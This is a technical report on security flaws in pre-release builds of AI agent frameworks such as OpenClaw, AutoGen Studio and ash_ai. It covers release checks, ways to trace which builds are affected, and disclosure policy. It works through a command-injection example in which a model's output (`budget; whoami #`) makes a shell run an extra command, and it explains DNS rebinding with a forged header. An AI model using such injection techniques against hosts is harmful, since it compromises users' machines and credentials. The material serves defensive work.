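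Several flaws can also combine into a more serious one. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit and Zhang, 2026) classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw. Three of the flaws, each rated moderate or high on its own, together allowed a language model's tool call to lead to running code on the host computer without a login. A maintainer who assessed them one at a time might have put off fixing all three. Unfinished code is probably more prone to such combinations because its developers have postponed more of the checks.

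The two studies are good evidence that ordinary weaknesses occur where an agent handles files, commands and credentials. However, neither compared OpenClaw with conventional software, and Akhond and colleagues did not test whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable. The argument that such weaknesses do more damage in an agent framework is based mainly on what the framework has permission to do.

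### Whether early builds are less secure overall

No published study seems to compare the security of pre-release and stable versions of agent frameworks. The closest evidence comes from web browsers, which, like agent frameworks, process untrusted content and have frequent test releases. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analyzes security reports up to September 2022 for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and separates flaws that affected stable releases from those that affected only development releases.

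| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports | 8,152 | 5,325 | 3,002 | 3,064 |
| Outside people who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Flaws that a second person also found | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Average days until a fix | 80.73 | 12.35 | 73.62 | 103.36 |

The number of reports depends on how many people were looking, so it doesn't show which releases were less secure. The researchers therefore asked how often a second person independently found a reported flaw, since a flaw that two people find is probably easy to find.

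Atefi and colleagues conclude from Chromium and Firefox data that flaws are easier to find in development releases than in stable ones. In Chromium, over six times as many outside people reported flaws in stable releases, and those flaws stayed unfixed over six times as long, but the rate of repeat discovery was only about double. One would expect a far higher rate with so many more people and so much more time. In Firefox, development releases had about 30% fewer outside reporters, but their flaws stayed open about 40% longer. Those differences roughly cancel out, and the rate of repeat discovery was still a third higher in development releases. The comparison is rough because it counts only people who reported something, not everyone who looked, but the gap between the expected and actual rates in Chromium is large.

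This is to be expected if testing works. People find the obvious flaws during development, and the ones that survive into the stable release are harder to spot. The early build also had those harder flaws, so it was probably less secure than the stable release it became. Users, however, choose between today's early build and today's stable release, which came from older code. The early build has any flaws the developers have added since then, but it may also have fixes that the stable release lacks, as Langflow's nightly build did.

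New code does not always lead to more reported flaws. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared two lines of Firefox. One added features every six weeks, with an average of 290,000 new lines of code per version, while the other received almost nothing but security fixes for a year. The study found no substantial increase in the rate of vulnerability disclosure after Firefox adopted the faster schedule, and most of the disclosed flaws were in older code. It suggests that new versions are relatively safe for a while because attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code.

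Both lines were finished releases, though. Every new feature had already been through eighteen weeks of development and testing, so the study is weak evidence about builds that have not. The period of safety is probably also shorter now that language models can read a large code change in minutes.

There is little data on whether early versions of open-source packages in general have more vulnerabilities than later ones. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) studied releases that fixed security flaws and found that 10.9% had version numbers below 1.0.0. It recommends that security-critical applications avoid such versions because vulnerabilities may be more common in them, but it did not test whether they are.

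Risk depends on how many people use a build as well as how many flaws it has, because attackers may ignore a build with few users. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All of the Chromium flaws and 88.9% of the Firefox ones affected stable releases, which have far more users. Early builds of agent frameworks may still attract attackers, because their users are often developers with valuable credentials. The malicious torchtriton package stole login keys and environment variables from people who had installed a nightly build.

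## What to check before publishing a build

Few projects can audit every nightly build, but maintainers can run a short set of automatic checks before publishing any pre-release package, including nightlies. Before a stable release, they can run a fuller set and have people review the results. Neither set protects someone who runs source-only code, so it makes sense to run the short set on pull requests too.

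### Which flaws to look for first

Past advisories give some idea of where to look for flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp". The search found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 packages. The researchers read each package's documentation to see what it did. 84 packages mainly ran or coordinated language models, and these accounted for 226 advisories. The other packages were supporting tools, such as databases, or had little to do with language models. The researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, excluding those for the unrelated packages.

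Command injection is a flaw that lets someone's input become part of a command the computer runs. Two overlapping entries in the standard catalogue of weaknesses cover it, and they appeared 11 and 9 times in the sample. One advisory can have both labels, so between 11% and 20% of the sample had at least one of them. Missing authentication, where a program performs a sensitive action without checking who is asking, appeared in at least 6% of the sample. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness specific to language models.

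*It's Not Just XSS Anymore* (Costa) covers 347 advisories from the first half of 2026 for AI tools on PyPI. Costa did the analysis for a company that sells vulnerability data. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 446 advisories for OpenClaw alone.

| | Shifat and colleagues, all 295 | Costa, 347 | Zhang and colleagues, 446 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | At most 4% | 8% | 2% |
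| Command injection | 7–14% | Not given | 7% |
| Missing or faulty authorization | Not given | 12% | 21% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 6% | 12% | 7% |

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Costa also found that 9% of the advisories involved a caller reaching someone else's data by changing an identifier in the request. One framework, PraisonAI, accounted for 120 of Costa's 347 advisories, so its mistakes may have skewed the percentages.

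Advisories probably understate missing authentication, because a project may consider a missing login a setting and never report it as a flaw. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers on the internet and found at least one authentication weakness in 380 of them. These were running servers, not frameworks, and some owners may have left them open deliberately.

The first check should be whether the build requires a login. Authorization flaws are more common, but a missing login check lets strangers reach everything behind it, and a program can test for it in seconds. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026), missing authentication and code injection in Google's Agent Development Kit together let anyone who could reach the server run code on it.

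Command and code execution should come second because such flaws are common and can give an attacker control of the whole machine. File access should come third. Authorization flaws are at least as common, but someone has to work out who should be allowed to do what before testing for them, so most of that work belongs at the second gate.

| Check | Before a pre-release package | Added before a stable release | Main cost |
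|---|---|---|---|
| Network routes | Refuse callers who have not logged in | Try one user's login on another user's data | A day or two to write, about a minute to run |
| Commands, files and code | A few narrow scanner rules | Trace each dangerous operation back to its input | Minutes for the scan, days for the tracing |
| Default settings | Flag any change since the last build | Review every default | An hour or two per release |
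| Built package | Compare its files with the repository | Install it on a clean machine and repeat the tests | Minutes once automated |
| Publishing rights | Use a credential that cannot publish stable releases | Have a second person approve the upload | Half a day to set up |

These times are rough estimates for a small framework. A large one with hundreds of routes would need longer.

### Testing the routes

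A route is an address at which a program accepts requests, such as the path AutoGen Studio used for its MCP WebSocket. Maintainers should get the list of routes from the running program, since a handwritten list soon goes out of date. Most web frameworks can print their routes, but the output may omit a second server on another port, so maintainers should also check which ports the program has opened.

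The maintainers then write down the few routes that anyone may use. The following test checks all the others:

```
app = start_installed_package(login = ON)
replace app.run_program and app.write_file with recorders
public = ["GET /health", "GET /login", "POST /login"]

for route in app.all_routes():           # includes WebSockets
    if route in public: continue
    request = valid_request_for(route)   # fail if none exists

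    clear recorders
    reply = send(request, credential = none)
    require reply is a refusal
    require recorders are empty

    reply = send(request, credential = test_user)
    require reply is not a refusal

    if route is a WebSocket:
        clear recorders
        reply = send(request, credential = test_user,
                     origin = "https://attacker.example")
        require reply is a refusal
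        require recorders are empty
```

The request sent without a login has to be valid, because a program may reject a malformed one before it reaches the point where it should check for a login. Sending the same request with a login tests whether it is valid. If the program refuses that too, the first refusal isn't evidence that the program requires a login.

The recorders log and block any attempt by the framework to start a program or write a file. They catch a handler that acts before checking permission and only then refuses the request, a mistake Zhang and colleagues warn about. The last part of the test covers a hostile web page that uses a logged-in developer's session.

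For AutoGen Studio's MCP WebSocket, the test could have sent a valid request, without a credential, to start a harmless program. The test would have failed because that path had no login check and would have accepted the request.

Passing the test with login switched on doesn't show that the build is safe for users who leave login off. If login is off by default, the maintainers should also run a version of the test that starts the package with its default settings. This version should confirm that the program listens only on localhost and refuses connections from other websites' pages.

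An access control test before a stable release needs two users. The first creates a file, a conversation and a stored credential, and the second tries to read, change and delete each of them. Someone who knows the intended access rules has to write the expected results, especially where users can share things.

### Tracing input to commands, files and code

A reviewer can start by finding the dangerous operations, which are the places where the framework starts a program, opens a file or evaluates text as code. The reviewer then traces each value used in those operations back to its origin. If a value came from a request or a model's output, the framework should check it before using it, and should treat model output with as much suspicion as a stranger's request.

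Suppose a tool searches a user's notes by passing the text `grep WORD notes.txt` to a command shell, with the model supplying WORD. If the model outputs `budget; whoami #`, the shell runs a second command, `whoami`, because a semicolon separates commands. `whoami` only prints the user's name, but an attacker could put any command there. The usual fix is to run `grep` directly and pass the word as a separate argument, so no shell interprets the semicolon. For a file path, the framework should first resolve any links and `..` parts, then check that the result is inside the permitted folder.

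Automatic scanners can do some of this work, though standard ones do poorly on agent frameworks. Zhang and colleagues tested Semgrep and CodeQL on 217 OpenClaw advisories. With standard security rules, Semgrep detected 22% and CodeQL 14%. When the researchers added rules written for agent frameworks, based on earlier advisories, the rates rose to 67% and 75%. The scoring was generous, because any alert in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection.

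The additional rules also raised many false alarms. On the June 2026 OpenClaw code, the Semgrep version produced 3,473 alerts, which would take one person about 290 hours to read at five minutes each. The researchers checked 25 alerts from each scanner, and only three in each group matched the weakness the rule described.

All six valid alerts came from narrow rules, such as those for a sandbox that is off by default or an authorization function that allows access by default. The rules that produced the most alerts produced no valid ones in the sample. A project could therefore run the narrow rules on every build and the broad ones only before a stable release.

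A scanner that does well on a benchmark may do poorly on a real framework. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) reports that its scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in 22 code samples, with six false alarms, in under a second. But *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scanner on Langflow and could not confirm any of the scanner's findings as real vulnerabilities. One false alarm was about dummy passwords in test files. The scan is quick, so it's worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence that the code is safe.

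AgentLens itself is closer to what a stable release needs. It maps the paths by which outside input can reach a dangerous operation, and a language model writes a realistic task to test each one. The tool then runs the agent on that task and checks whether the agent did anything forbidden. It tested 70 paths across five coding agents and found 44 vulnerabilities, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent, not counting the time human experts spent confirming the results.

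The tool also found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. The model it uses, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two when researchers ran it without the rest of the system. Newer models may do better alone, but even the full system missed five known flaws. Maintainers might also dispute some of its findings, such as one about an agent that writes insecure database queries because it follows a project's coding guidelines.

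### Default settings, package contents and publishing rights

For each default setting, the reviewer should ask what a stranger could do to a user who never changed it. The most important defaults are the network address the program listens on, whether it requires a login, and which actions the agent can take without approval. The reviewer should also check how much detail error messages include, since they can contain credentials.

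A default setting that is tolerable on a laptop may be dangerous on a server. According to the news site Forkast, a deployment command in Google's Agent Development Kit put an endpoint with no authentication on the public internet. Reviewers should recheck the defaults for each deployment method the project documents.

The repository and the built package can differ, as the xz backdoor showed, so the maintainers should inspect both. Python packages usually ship as wheels, which are zip archives, so any zip tool can list their files. For JavaScript, `npm pack --dry-run` lists what a package would contain. An automatic check can compare the list with the repository and flag anything unexpected, such as a file of access keys or an unfinished module. It should also compare file contents, because an attacker can alter a file without renaming it. The route test should run on the installed package,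 since that is what users will have.

An inspection before upload can't catch a package that someone else uploads with a stolen credential. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. It was on PyPI for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Maintainers can set up an alert for any new version of their package on the index that their pipeline didn't build.

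Willison points out that an attacker could get in through anyone with the right to publish a package. The same is true of the process that publishes nightly builds. In the Cline incident, that process's credentials could also publish production packages.

It is safer to publish nightly builds under a separate package name, with a credential that works only for that name. Using separate credentials for nightly and stable builds isn't enough if both can upload to the same package. PyPI's upload tokens, for example, can be limited to one project but not to its pre-release versions. The drawback of separate packages is that to switch between them, users have to uninstall one and install the other. The nightly and stable processes also shouldn't share temporary files.

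### The six flaws in ash_ai

The ash_ai package adds language-model features to Ash, an application framework for the programming language Elixir. Hex (2026), the Elixir package index, lists six security advisories for it, all dated 31 August 2026. All six flaws were in earlier public versions, and version 1.0.0 fixed them.

| Flaw | First affected version |
|---|---|
| The server could run text from a request as code | 0.1.0 |
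| Error messages could reveal credentials for an outside AI service | 0.1.0 |
| A caller could change or delete records without identifying them | 0.6.0 |
| The agent could get stuck in an endless loop | 0.6.0 |
| Error messages could reveal internal details to chat users | 0.6.0 |
| A forged header could defeat the MCP server's origin check | 0.8.0 |

The worst flaw let the server run text from a request as code. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation (EEF), which issued the CVE identifier, explains that ash_ai treated prompts as templates, which can contain Elixir code. Developers could build a prompt from a user's request, and the documentation showed them how. Anyone who could send such a request could therefore include code in it, which the server would run before contacting the language model.

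The origin check failed because it relied on information the caller could control. An attacker could temporarily point a website's name at the user's own computer, a technique called DNS rebinding, so that the browser treated the local MCP server as part of that site. The page could then add a header that falsely marked the connection as encrypted, and the check would pass. According to EEF (2026), the fixed version accepts only localhost origins unless the developer lists others. The route test above would have missed this flaw because it sends an ordinary foreign origin without the forged header.

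Callahan (2026), in *ash_ai 6-CVE Cluster Exposes the Full Agent Stack*, reports that the researcher Peter Ullrich found all six flaws with a language model's help, but cites no source. EEF's record of the worst flaw credits Ullrich with finding it but does not describe his method. The flaws and their fixes are well documented, but the claim that a model helped find them relies on this one news article.

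It is also unclear whether the maintainers planned the review as a condition of releasing 1.0.0. Either way, it removed six known flaws from the version many users would take as the first finished one. It could not rule out others, and readers can't tell from the advisories how much of the code anyone examined.

The review also came too late for people who were already using the package. OSV's *CVE-2026-77956* (2026) lists 38 affected versions, from 0.1.0 to 0.8.2, none with an alpha or beta suffix. Hex had counted about 216,000 downloads of all versions by then, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of users was probably far smaller. A code audit can't show whether any users had been attacked.

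The worst flaw was already in version 0.1.0, so the best time to look for it was before that release. Waiting for 1.0 makes sense for an expensive review, because the code has settled by then, but the quick checks are most useful when a feature first becomes public.

### How this compares with NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives general advice in its *Secure Software Development Framework* (version 1.1, 2022). It recommends that software producers set criteria for security checks, review their code, test the running program and choose secure default settings. It also recommends that they protect the code from tampering and give users a way to verify a release. Every check at the two gates falls under one of these recommendations.

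The framework describes the results a software producer should achieve and lets each organization choose methods that suit its risks. It doesn't specify tests such as sending every WebSocket a request without a login, and it has no lighter set of practices for pre-release packages. A project that judged the risk to be low could follow the framework and still publish nightly builds with almost no checks. NIST's 2024 companion guide for generative AI mostly covers model development, so it adds little for maintainers of the software around the models.

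The NIST framework also covers matters that a gate can't, such as assigning responsibility for security and learning from past flaws. A company can use it to organize a whole department, but a small volunteer team with only a weekend to spare would do better to start with the route test.

### Whether the gates would slow prototypes too much

Maintainers of a research prototype can reasonably object to testing code they may delete next week, since they publish early to find out which features are worth keeping. If the checks are too slow, maintainers may stop publishing packages and tell users to run the main branch instead, which could leave those users with no checks at all.

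This is a good argument against requiring a full audit before every nightly build, but a much weaker one against automated checks that take a few minutes. Maintainers who don't have time even for those can leave an unfinished route out of the package until it has a login check.

More generally, leaving out features may make a build more secure. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested a set of attacks on several agents. Every attack worked on OpenClaw, which the paper attributes to OpenClaw's many features and immature code. Only seven worked on IronClaw, which had fewer features and a more deliberate approach to security. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

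The ash_ai flaws give a rough idea of what the short gate would catch. A narrow rule that flags any code that runs text as a program should have found the worst one. Another that flags error details in replies might have found one or both of the leaks. The endless loop, the forged header and the faulty record check would probably have got through. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws such a gate prevents across many projects, so the claim that a few checks catch the most damaging flaws is plausible but unproven. The claim is most convincing for missing login checks, because a test can try every route the program lists.

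## How to find out which builds carry a flaw

Some flaws get past any set of checks, so maintainers sometimes learn of one after they have published the code. They then need to know which builds contain it, so that they can warn the right people and tell them what to install instead. The work has six steps:

1. Find the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it.
2. List the tags and branches that contain the flaw but not the fix.
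3. Download every package published in that period, including pre-releases.
4. Search each package for the vulnerable code.
5. Test whether an attacker could reach that code.
6. Estimate how many people installed the affected builds.

In its post about AutoJack, Microsoft wrote that the affected code "never shipped in a published package". The Hacker News then opened two pre-release packages on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable handler in both. Working through the steps for AutoGen Studio shows how the two accounts came to differ.

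### Finding the two commits

The fix commit is usually easy to find because someone has just written it. For AutoJack, it is b047730, from 11 March 2026. The fix also shows what to look for in older code. This fix stopped the WebSocket handler from reading a program's description from the request's address, so the flaw began when the line that did this first appeared.

Git can search a repository's history for that line:

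```
git log -S'query_params.get("server_params")' --format="%h %cI %s"
git tag --contains START --no-contains FIX
git branch -r --contains START --no-contains FIX
```

The first command lists commits that added or removed the text in quotation marks. Someone has to read the results, since a commit may only have moved the code from another file. The other two commands list the tags and branches that contain the commit that introduced the flaw (START) but not the fix (FIX).

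If no single line identifies the flaw, `git bisect` can find the commit that introduced it by repeatedly testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one. Searching 1,000 commits takes about ten tests.

Comparing commits in this way is more reliable than comparing dates. Two lists of AutoGen's commits date the same change to 25 and 26 March 2026, probably because they use different time zones. However, when developers copy a fix to an older release branch, the copy gets a new hash, so these Git commands still list that branch as unfixed.

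Public records suggest that the MCP route reached AutoGen Studio's main branch between 27 May and 16 July 2025. The stable release, 0.4.2.2, doesn't have the route, and DepScope's *autogenstudio*, a page in a catalogue of package data, lists that release's last update as 27 May. The second dev build, which has the route, came out on 23 July, according to pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, a page of download statistics. In a copy of the repository from August, Microsoft's last change to Studio's code was on 16 July.

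If the developers built that package from the main branch, the route was there by 16 July and was probably added in the 50 days up to that date. The change on 16 July is the most likely source. Its title mentions support for "workbenches", AutoGen's term for sets of tools, which can come from MCP servers. But the title doesn't mention the route, so only the full commit history can confirm when it was added.

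When one repository holds several packages, the list of tags can include releases of packages other than the flawed one. AutoGen's repository contains both the framework and Studio, and framework versions 0.7.0 to 0.7.5 appear in its commit list between late July and the end of September 2025. Anyone who downloaded GitHub's archive of the repository for one of those versions therefore probably got Studio's flawed code too, even though the framework's packages on PyPI are separate.

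Microsoft's commit list shows no changes to the main branch between 4 October 2025 and the fix on 11 March 2026, so everyone who copied the branch during those five months got the same flawed code.

### Collecting every package

PyPI's release history for a project includes its pre-releases, but some projects publish early builds under a separate package name. SkyPilot (2026), a system for running AI workloads, publishes its nightly builds as `skypilot-nightly`, so an investigator who checks only the main package will miss them.

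Public catalogues can help. For example, ecosyste.ms' *agent-dev-cli* gives the date, download link and hash of each version of an agent debugging tool. The five newest versions are all numbered as betas, so an investigator who left out pre-releases would miss them.

Each version may also come as more than one file, and the files' contents can differ. PyPI had the earlier Studio build 0.4.0.dev38 as both a source archive and a wheel, each about 2 MB. If that is typical, all 129 versions of Studio that DepScope counts would fit in about half a gigabyte. A script could search them in minutes, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

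Investigators should open the published packages, because the repository may not show everything that reached users. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* describes two versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, a different product from AutoGen, that attackers published on PyPI to steal cloud and build-system credentials. An investigator shouldn't install a package just to inspect it. Even pip's download command may run a source archive's build script, so it's safer to save the file from PyPI's website and unpack it with an ordinary archive tool.

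### Searching for the vulnerable code

The best text to search for is code that the fix removed. A build that contains the line reading `server_params` from the request's address almost certainly has the old handler. Searching only for `StdioServerParams`, the name of the object that describes an MCP server, is much less reliable because the fixed code may still use it.

A search for the route's full path can miss the route, because the handler code that Microsoft published contains only `/ws/{session_id}` and another part of the program adds the beginning. Microsoft's researchers avoided this problem in 0.4.2.2 by also looking for the handler's file and for code in the main application file that connected an MCP route to the server. They found neither. This fits DepScope's list of dependencies for the stable release, which includes AutoGen's extensions package without its MCP option.

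For AutoGen Studio, a full search would record several things about each file:

```
for file in every wheel and source archive:
    unpack file without installing it
    handler   = code that reads "server_params" from the address
    connected = app.py adds the MCP route to the server
    exemption = login check skips "/api/mcp"
    record version, handler, connected, exemption
```

The published accounts fill in part of the resulting table.

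| Build | Handler takes the command from the request | Login check skips MCP paths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4.2.2 (stable) | No | Contradictory | Microsoft |
| 0.4.3.dev1 | Yes | Not reported | The Hacker News |
| 0.4.3.dev2 | Yes | Not reported | The Hacker News |
| Main branch before the fix | Yes | Yes | Microsoft |
| Main branch after the fix | No | No | Microsoft |

### How one package led to a wrong statement

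Microsoft describes 0.4.2.2 as "the current published release". A plain install command fetches this version, so inspecting it was the right way to find out whether ordinary users were exposed. They were not, and The Hacker News reports the same.

But Microsoft also concluded that no package on PyPI had ever contained the code. One package can't establish that. This one was a particularly poor choice because it probably predated the MCP route, and so would have looked clean even if every later package had the flaw. The only later packages anyone has reported are the two dev builds, and both have the flaw.

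This mistake is easy to make because sites differ on which version counts as "latest". DepScope leaves out pre-releases and gives the package's version as 0.4.2.2, while pepy.tech includes them and gives the latest as 0.4.3.dev2. DepScope also marks the package as "safe to use" with no known vulnerabilities, which a user of a dev build could easily misread as covering that build too.

The error also affected the advice. Microsoft wrote that only developers who had built Studio from the main branch were exposed, so someone who had installed 0.4.3.dev2 from PyPI would have concluded that they did not need to act. *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution* (Toulas, 2026) repeated the claim four days after the disclosure. A copy of Microsoft's post from 19 August 2026 still had the original wording.

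A more accurate statement would have been: "The current stable release, 0.4.2.2, does not contain the flaw. The pre-release packages 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2 contain it, and so do copies of the main branch from before commit b047730." This is barely longer, and the people who need to act can see from it that they are affected.

### A login exemption with no route behind it

Microsoft's post also contradicts itself about the stable release. It quotes the code that made the login check skip paths beginning with `/api/mcp` and attributes this code to "the version on PyPI". But its search of 0.4.2.2 found no match for `/api/mcp`. If the quoted code had been in that package, the search should have found it.

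Perhaps the quotation came from one of the dev builds, which were also on PyPI, or from the main branch with the wrong label. The search could also have been faulty. A wrong label seems more likely, because the search result fits the missing file and the missing route. Anyone can settle the question by searching the stable package:

```
pip download autogenstudio==0.4.2.2 --no-deps --only-binary=:all:
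unzip -q autogenstudio-0.4.2.2-*.whl -d stable
grep -rn "/api/mcp" stable
```

If the last command prints a line from the login code, the exemption was in the stable release. If it prints nothing, Microsoft mislabelled the quotation.

The exemption would have been harmless there in any case, because the package had no MCP route. A request to that path would have skipped the login check and then got a "not found" error. If a later build had added the route without its own login check, the same exemption would have become part of a serious flaw.

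Developers can easily leave part of a flaw in a release this way, because they often prepare for a feature before they finish it. The design of AutoGen Studio's login feature could have made the exemption seem reasonable. Microsoft wrote that, with this change, WebSocket connections must include a login token in their address, which left the WebSocket handlers to check it. Navigara's *autogen* (2026), an analysis of activity in the repository, dates the change to 14 March 2025, well before the stable release. Skipping the general login check was safe for a WebSocket whose handler checked the token, but developers later added the MCP handler without that check.

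An investigator should therefore search for each part of a flaw separately and count a build as affected only if it has all the parts an attacker needs. For AutoJack, the essential part is the handler. Login was off by default, and the login check couldn't vet WebSocket connections as they opened anyway, so a build with the old handler was open to attack with or without the exemption. A build with only the exemption is safe but worth noting in the project's records, because a later change could make it dangerous.

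### Testing whether an attacker can reach the code

A package can contain vulnerable code that never runs. The application may never load the file, or the file may need a library that the package doesn't install. The Hacker News inspected the two dev builds but did not report attacking them. Its findings are strong evidence that the builds were vulnerable, but a test attack would remove the remaining doubt.

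The tester installs the exact build in a disposable virtual machine, starts it, and sends the WebSocket a request to run a harmless program, such as one that creates an empty file. If the file appears, the code is reachable. The tester then repeats the attempt with login switched on, and from a web page on another machine. The web page test would also show whether the origin check in those builds worked, which is unclear from the published accounts of AutoJack.

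An old build may behave differently today because the installer pulls in newer dependencies. In uv, the `--exclude-newer` option ignores packages published after a chosen date. For the second dev build, a date in late July 2025 would roughly recreate the dependencies its first users had.

The same test should also run on a build known to be vulnerable and on one reported to be fixed. If the attack fails on every build, even the vulnerable one, the test may be broken. If it succeeds on the build reported to be fixed, the fix is incomplete or missing. JFrog's researchers discovered this way that Langflow 1.8.2 was still vulnerable.

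### The timeline

| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Date of stable release 0.4.2.2 | |
| 16 July 2025 | MCP route on the main branch, probably by this date | 50 |
| 23 July 2025 | Developers publish 0.4.3.dev2 | 7 |
| 11 March 2026 | Fix reaches the main branch | 231 |
| 18 June 2026 | Microsoft discloses AutoJack | 99 |

The second dev build was therefore available for 330 days before the public disclosure. For the last 99 of those days, anyone could read the fix in the repository, but users of the dev builds had no fixed package to install.

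The maintainers do not seem to have published a package with the March fix. In a copy of the main branch from August 2026, that fix was still Microsoft's last change to Studio's main code folder, and the file that sets the package's version had not changed since 6 August 2025. pepy.tech lists 0.4.3.dev2 as the newest version, but would list a fixed build instead if one had been published with a higher number.

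A fixed package also looks unlikely soon. The developers added a note about maintenance to the project's README in October 2025, and Navigara found only one active engineer and no feature work in the whole AutoGen repository in the 90 days to 22 November 2026.

The maintainers had not yanked the dev builds when The Hacker News checked in June. They may have done so since, but the later records don't cover yanks. Users can check on PyPI, which marks yanked versions in a project's release history.

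### Estimating how many people were exposed

pepy.tech counts 31,724 downloads of AutoGen Studio in 30 days. This number says little about how many people AutoJack put at risk. It covers every version of the package, and it includes automated traffic, such as test systems that install a fresh copy for each run.

The breakdown by version is more useful, and it lists eight versions, neither of them a dev build. In the latest quarter on the page, the stable release had about 30,600 of roughly 91,000 downloads, and the least downloaded of the eight had about 1,700. If these are the eight most downloaded versions, the two dev builds together had at most about 3,400 downloads, or less than 4% of the total.

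The number of people who downloaded the dev builds was probably much smaller than the number of downloads. About 43,000 downloads were of versions that the page doesn't name. If there are 121 of these, they averaged around 350 downloads each, although few people would have a reason to install most of them. Much of this traffic probably came from services that copy or scan everything on PyPI, and those services would have fetched the dev builds too.

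Download counts can also underestimate the number of users. A company may download a package once and distribute it to hundreds of employees from its own server. The quarterly figure also may not cover the weeks after 23 July 2025, and a dev build is likely to attract most of its users when it is new.

The maintainers could make a better estimate from PyPI's public download records, which include the version, the date and the program that fetched the file. They could count downloads of the two dev builds since July 2025 and leave out known copying tools. The result would still be a count of downloads, but it would cover the right builds and period.

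PyPI's figures don't include people who copied the main branch. Toulas notes that AutoGen has more than 59,000 stars and nearly 9,000 forks on GitHub, but those counts cover the whole framework, not just Studio. A star is only a bookmark, and many people who fork a repository never run Studio. Among people who installed an affected build, AutoJack threatened only those running Studio when a hostile page opened on the same machine.

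An organization can check its own computers more reliably by running `pip show autogenstudio`, which prints the installed version and so identifies either dev build. Microsoft warns that standard software inventories may miss packages installed with pip, and recommends searching records of files and running programs as well.

The version number may not identify flawed copies of the main branch, because it stayed at 0.7.2 from August 2025 until after the fix. The reliable check is to open the installed `mcp.py` and see whether the handler still reads `server_params` from the request URL.

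## Reporting and fixing a flaw in unreleased code

How to handle a flaw depends on which builds contain it. If a stable release has the flaw, maintainers usually want a private report and keep the details private until users can install a fix. If only early builds have it, some maintainers fix it in public like any other bug, while others still want a private report.

### Making the report

A person who finds a flaw should normally report it privately, even if it seems to affect only the main branch. The finder may be wrong about which builds have it, as Microsoft's researchers were about AutoJack. Nobody can take back a public report, so it is safer to start with a private one, which maintainers can publish an hour later. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, also let reporters start in private when they are unsure how serious a flaw is, though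 they prefer public reports of less serious flaws.

A vulnerability report should identify the exact code. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) asks for the file and line range, the version or commit hash, a working demonstration, the impact and a suggested remedy. The demonstration can target either the latest release or the current main branch. For unreleased code, the commit hash is more useful than the version number, because the version number may stay the same when the code changes.

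The report also has to show that an attacker gains something the project doesn't intend to allow. According to *OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, GitHub listed 109 OpenClaw reports rated critical, and the maintainers had closed 95 of them as invalid. Some reporters had complained that the agent could run commands, which is an intended function. Maintainers can't stop other work for every security report when fifteen arrive a day, as they could with five a year. OpenClaw's policy therefore states what the project trusts and which reports it will close, such as those about prompt injection that doesn't cross a security boundary.

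Rules of this kind can exclude too much when a project copies them from ordinary software. Django, the Python web framework, does not issue security releases for flaws that affect only local development, which makes sense because its built-in development server should never run a public website. AutoGen Studio is itself a local development tool, so the same rule would have excluded AutoJack.

### Policies on unreleased code

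| Project | Flaw only on the main branch | Flaw in a stable release |
|---|---|---|
| Django | Public fix | Private fix, then packages and announcement on one day |
| curl | Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | Public fix if low or medium severity, private if high or critical |
| OpenClaw | Private report, with no separate rule | Private report |
| MicroClaw | Private report | Private report, but maintainers may fix the main branch first |

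Django's developers support the main branch, but if a flaw there isn't in any stable version, they fix it in public without their disclosure process. There is a good case for this, because people who run the main branch can fetch a fix as soon as the maintainers merge it. Preparing the fix in secret would leave them exposed for longer, and fewer people could review it.

curl's developers go further. "Only curl releases are ever considered secure", their policy states, and insecure code in the repository between releases does not count as a vulnerability. Neither does a flaw in a feature that is off by default and documented as experimental. They have also become more open about flaws in released code. *The life of a curl security bug* (2017) describes a process that kept security fixes in a private branch, whereas curl now reserves private branches for high and critical flaws.

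Both rules suit projects whose users mostly stay on stable releases. Users of agent frameworks often run early builds on machines that hold valuable credentials, which is a reason to keep more reports private. OpenClaw makes no exception for the main branch. The *Security Policy* of MicroClaw, a smaller agent framework, lists the main branch as a supported version. Its maintainers may fix that branch first and then decide whether to fix the latest release too. If both have the flaw, this order protects users of the main branch while everyone else remains exposed.

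None of these rules specifically covers pre-release packages. The argument for fixing flaws in public is weaker for these packages because users can't install the fix until someone builds a new version. Users of nightly builds wait a day at most, but users of a project that publishes a test build every few months could wait much longer.

The policies also set no number of users above which a flaw in a pre-release should be handled privately. A download count would be a poor threshold because automated traffic inflates it. How people get the build is a better guide. If a plain install command fetches it or the project's documentation recommends it, the maintainers should treat it like a stable release. If only testers would request it, private handling is still worthwhile when the flaw is serious and a replacement package is more than a day or so away.

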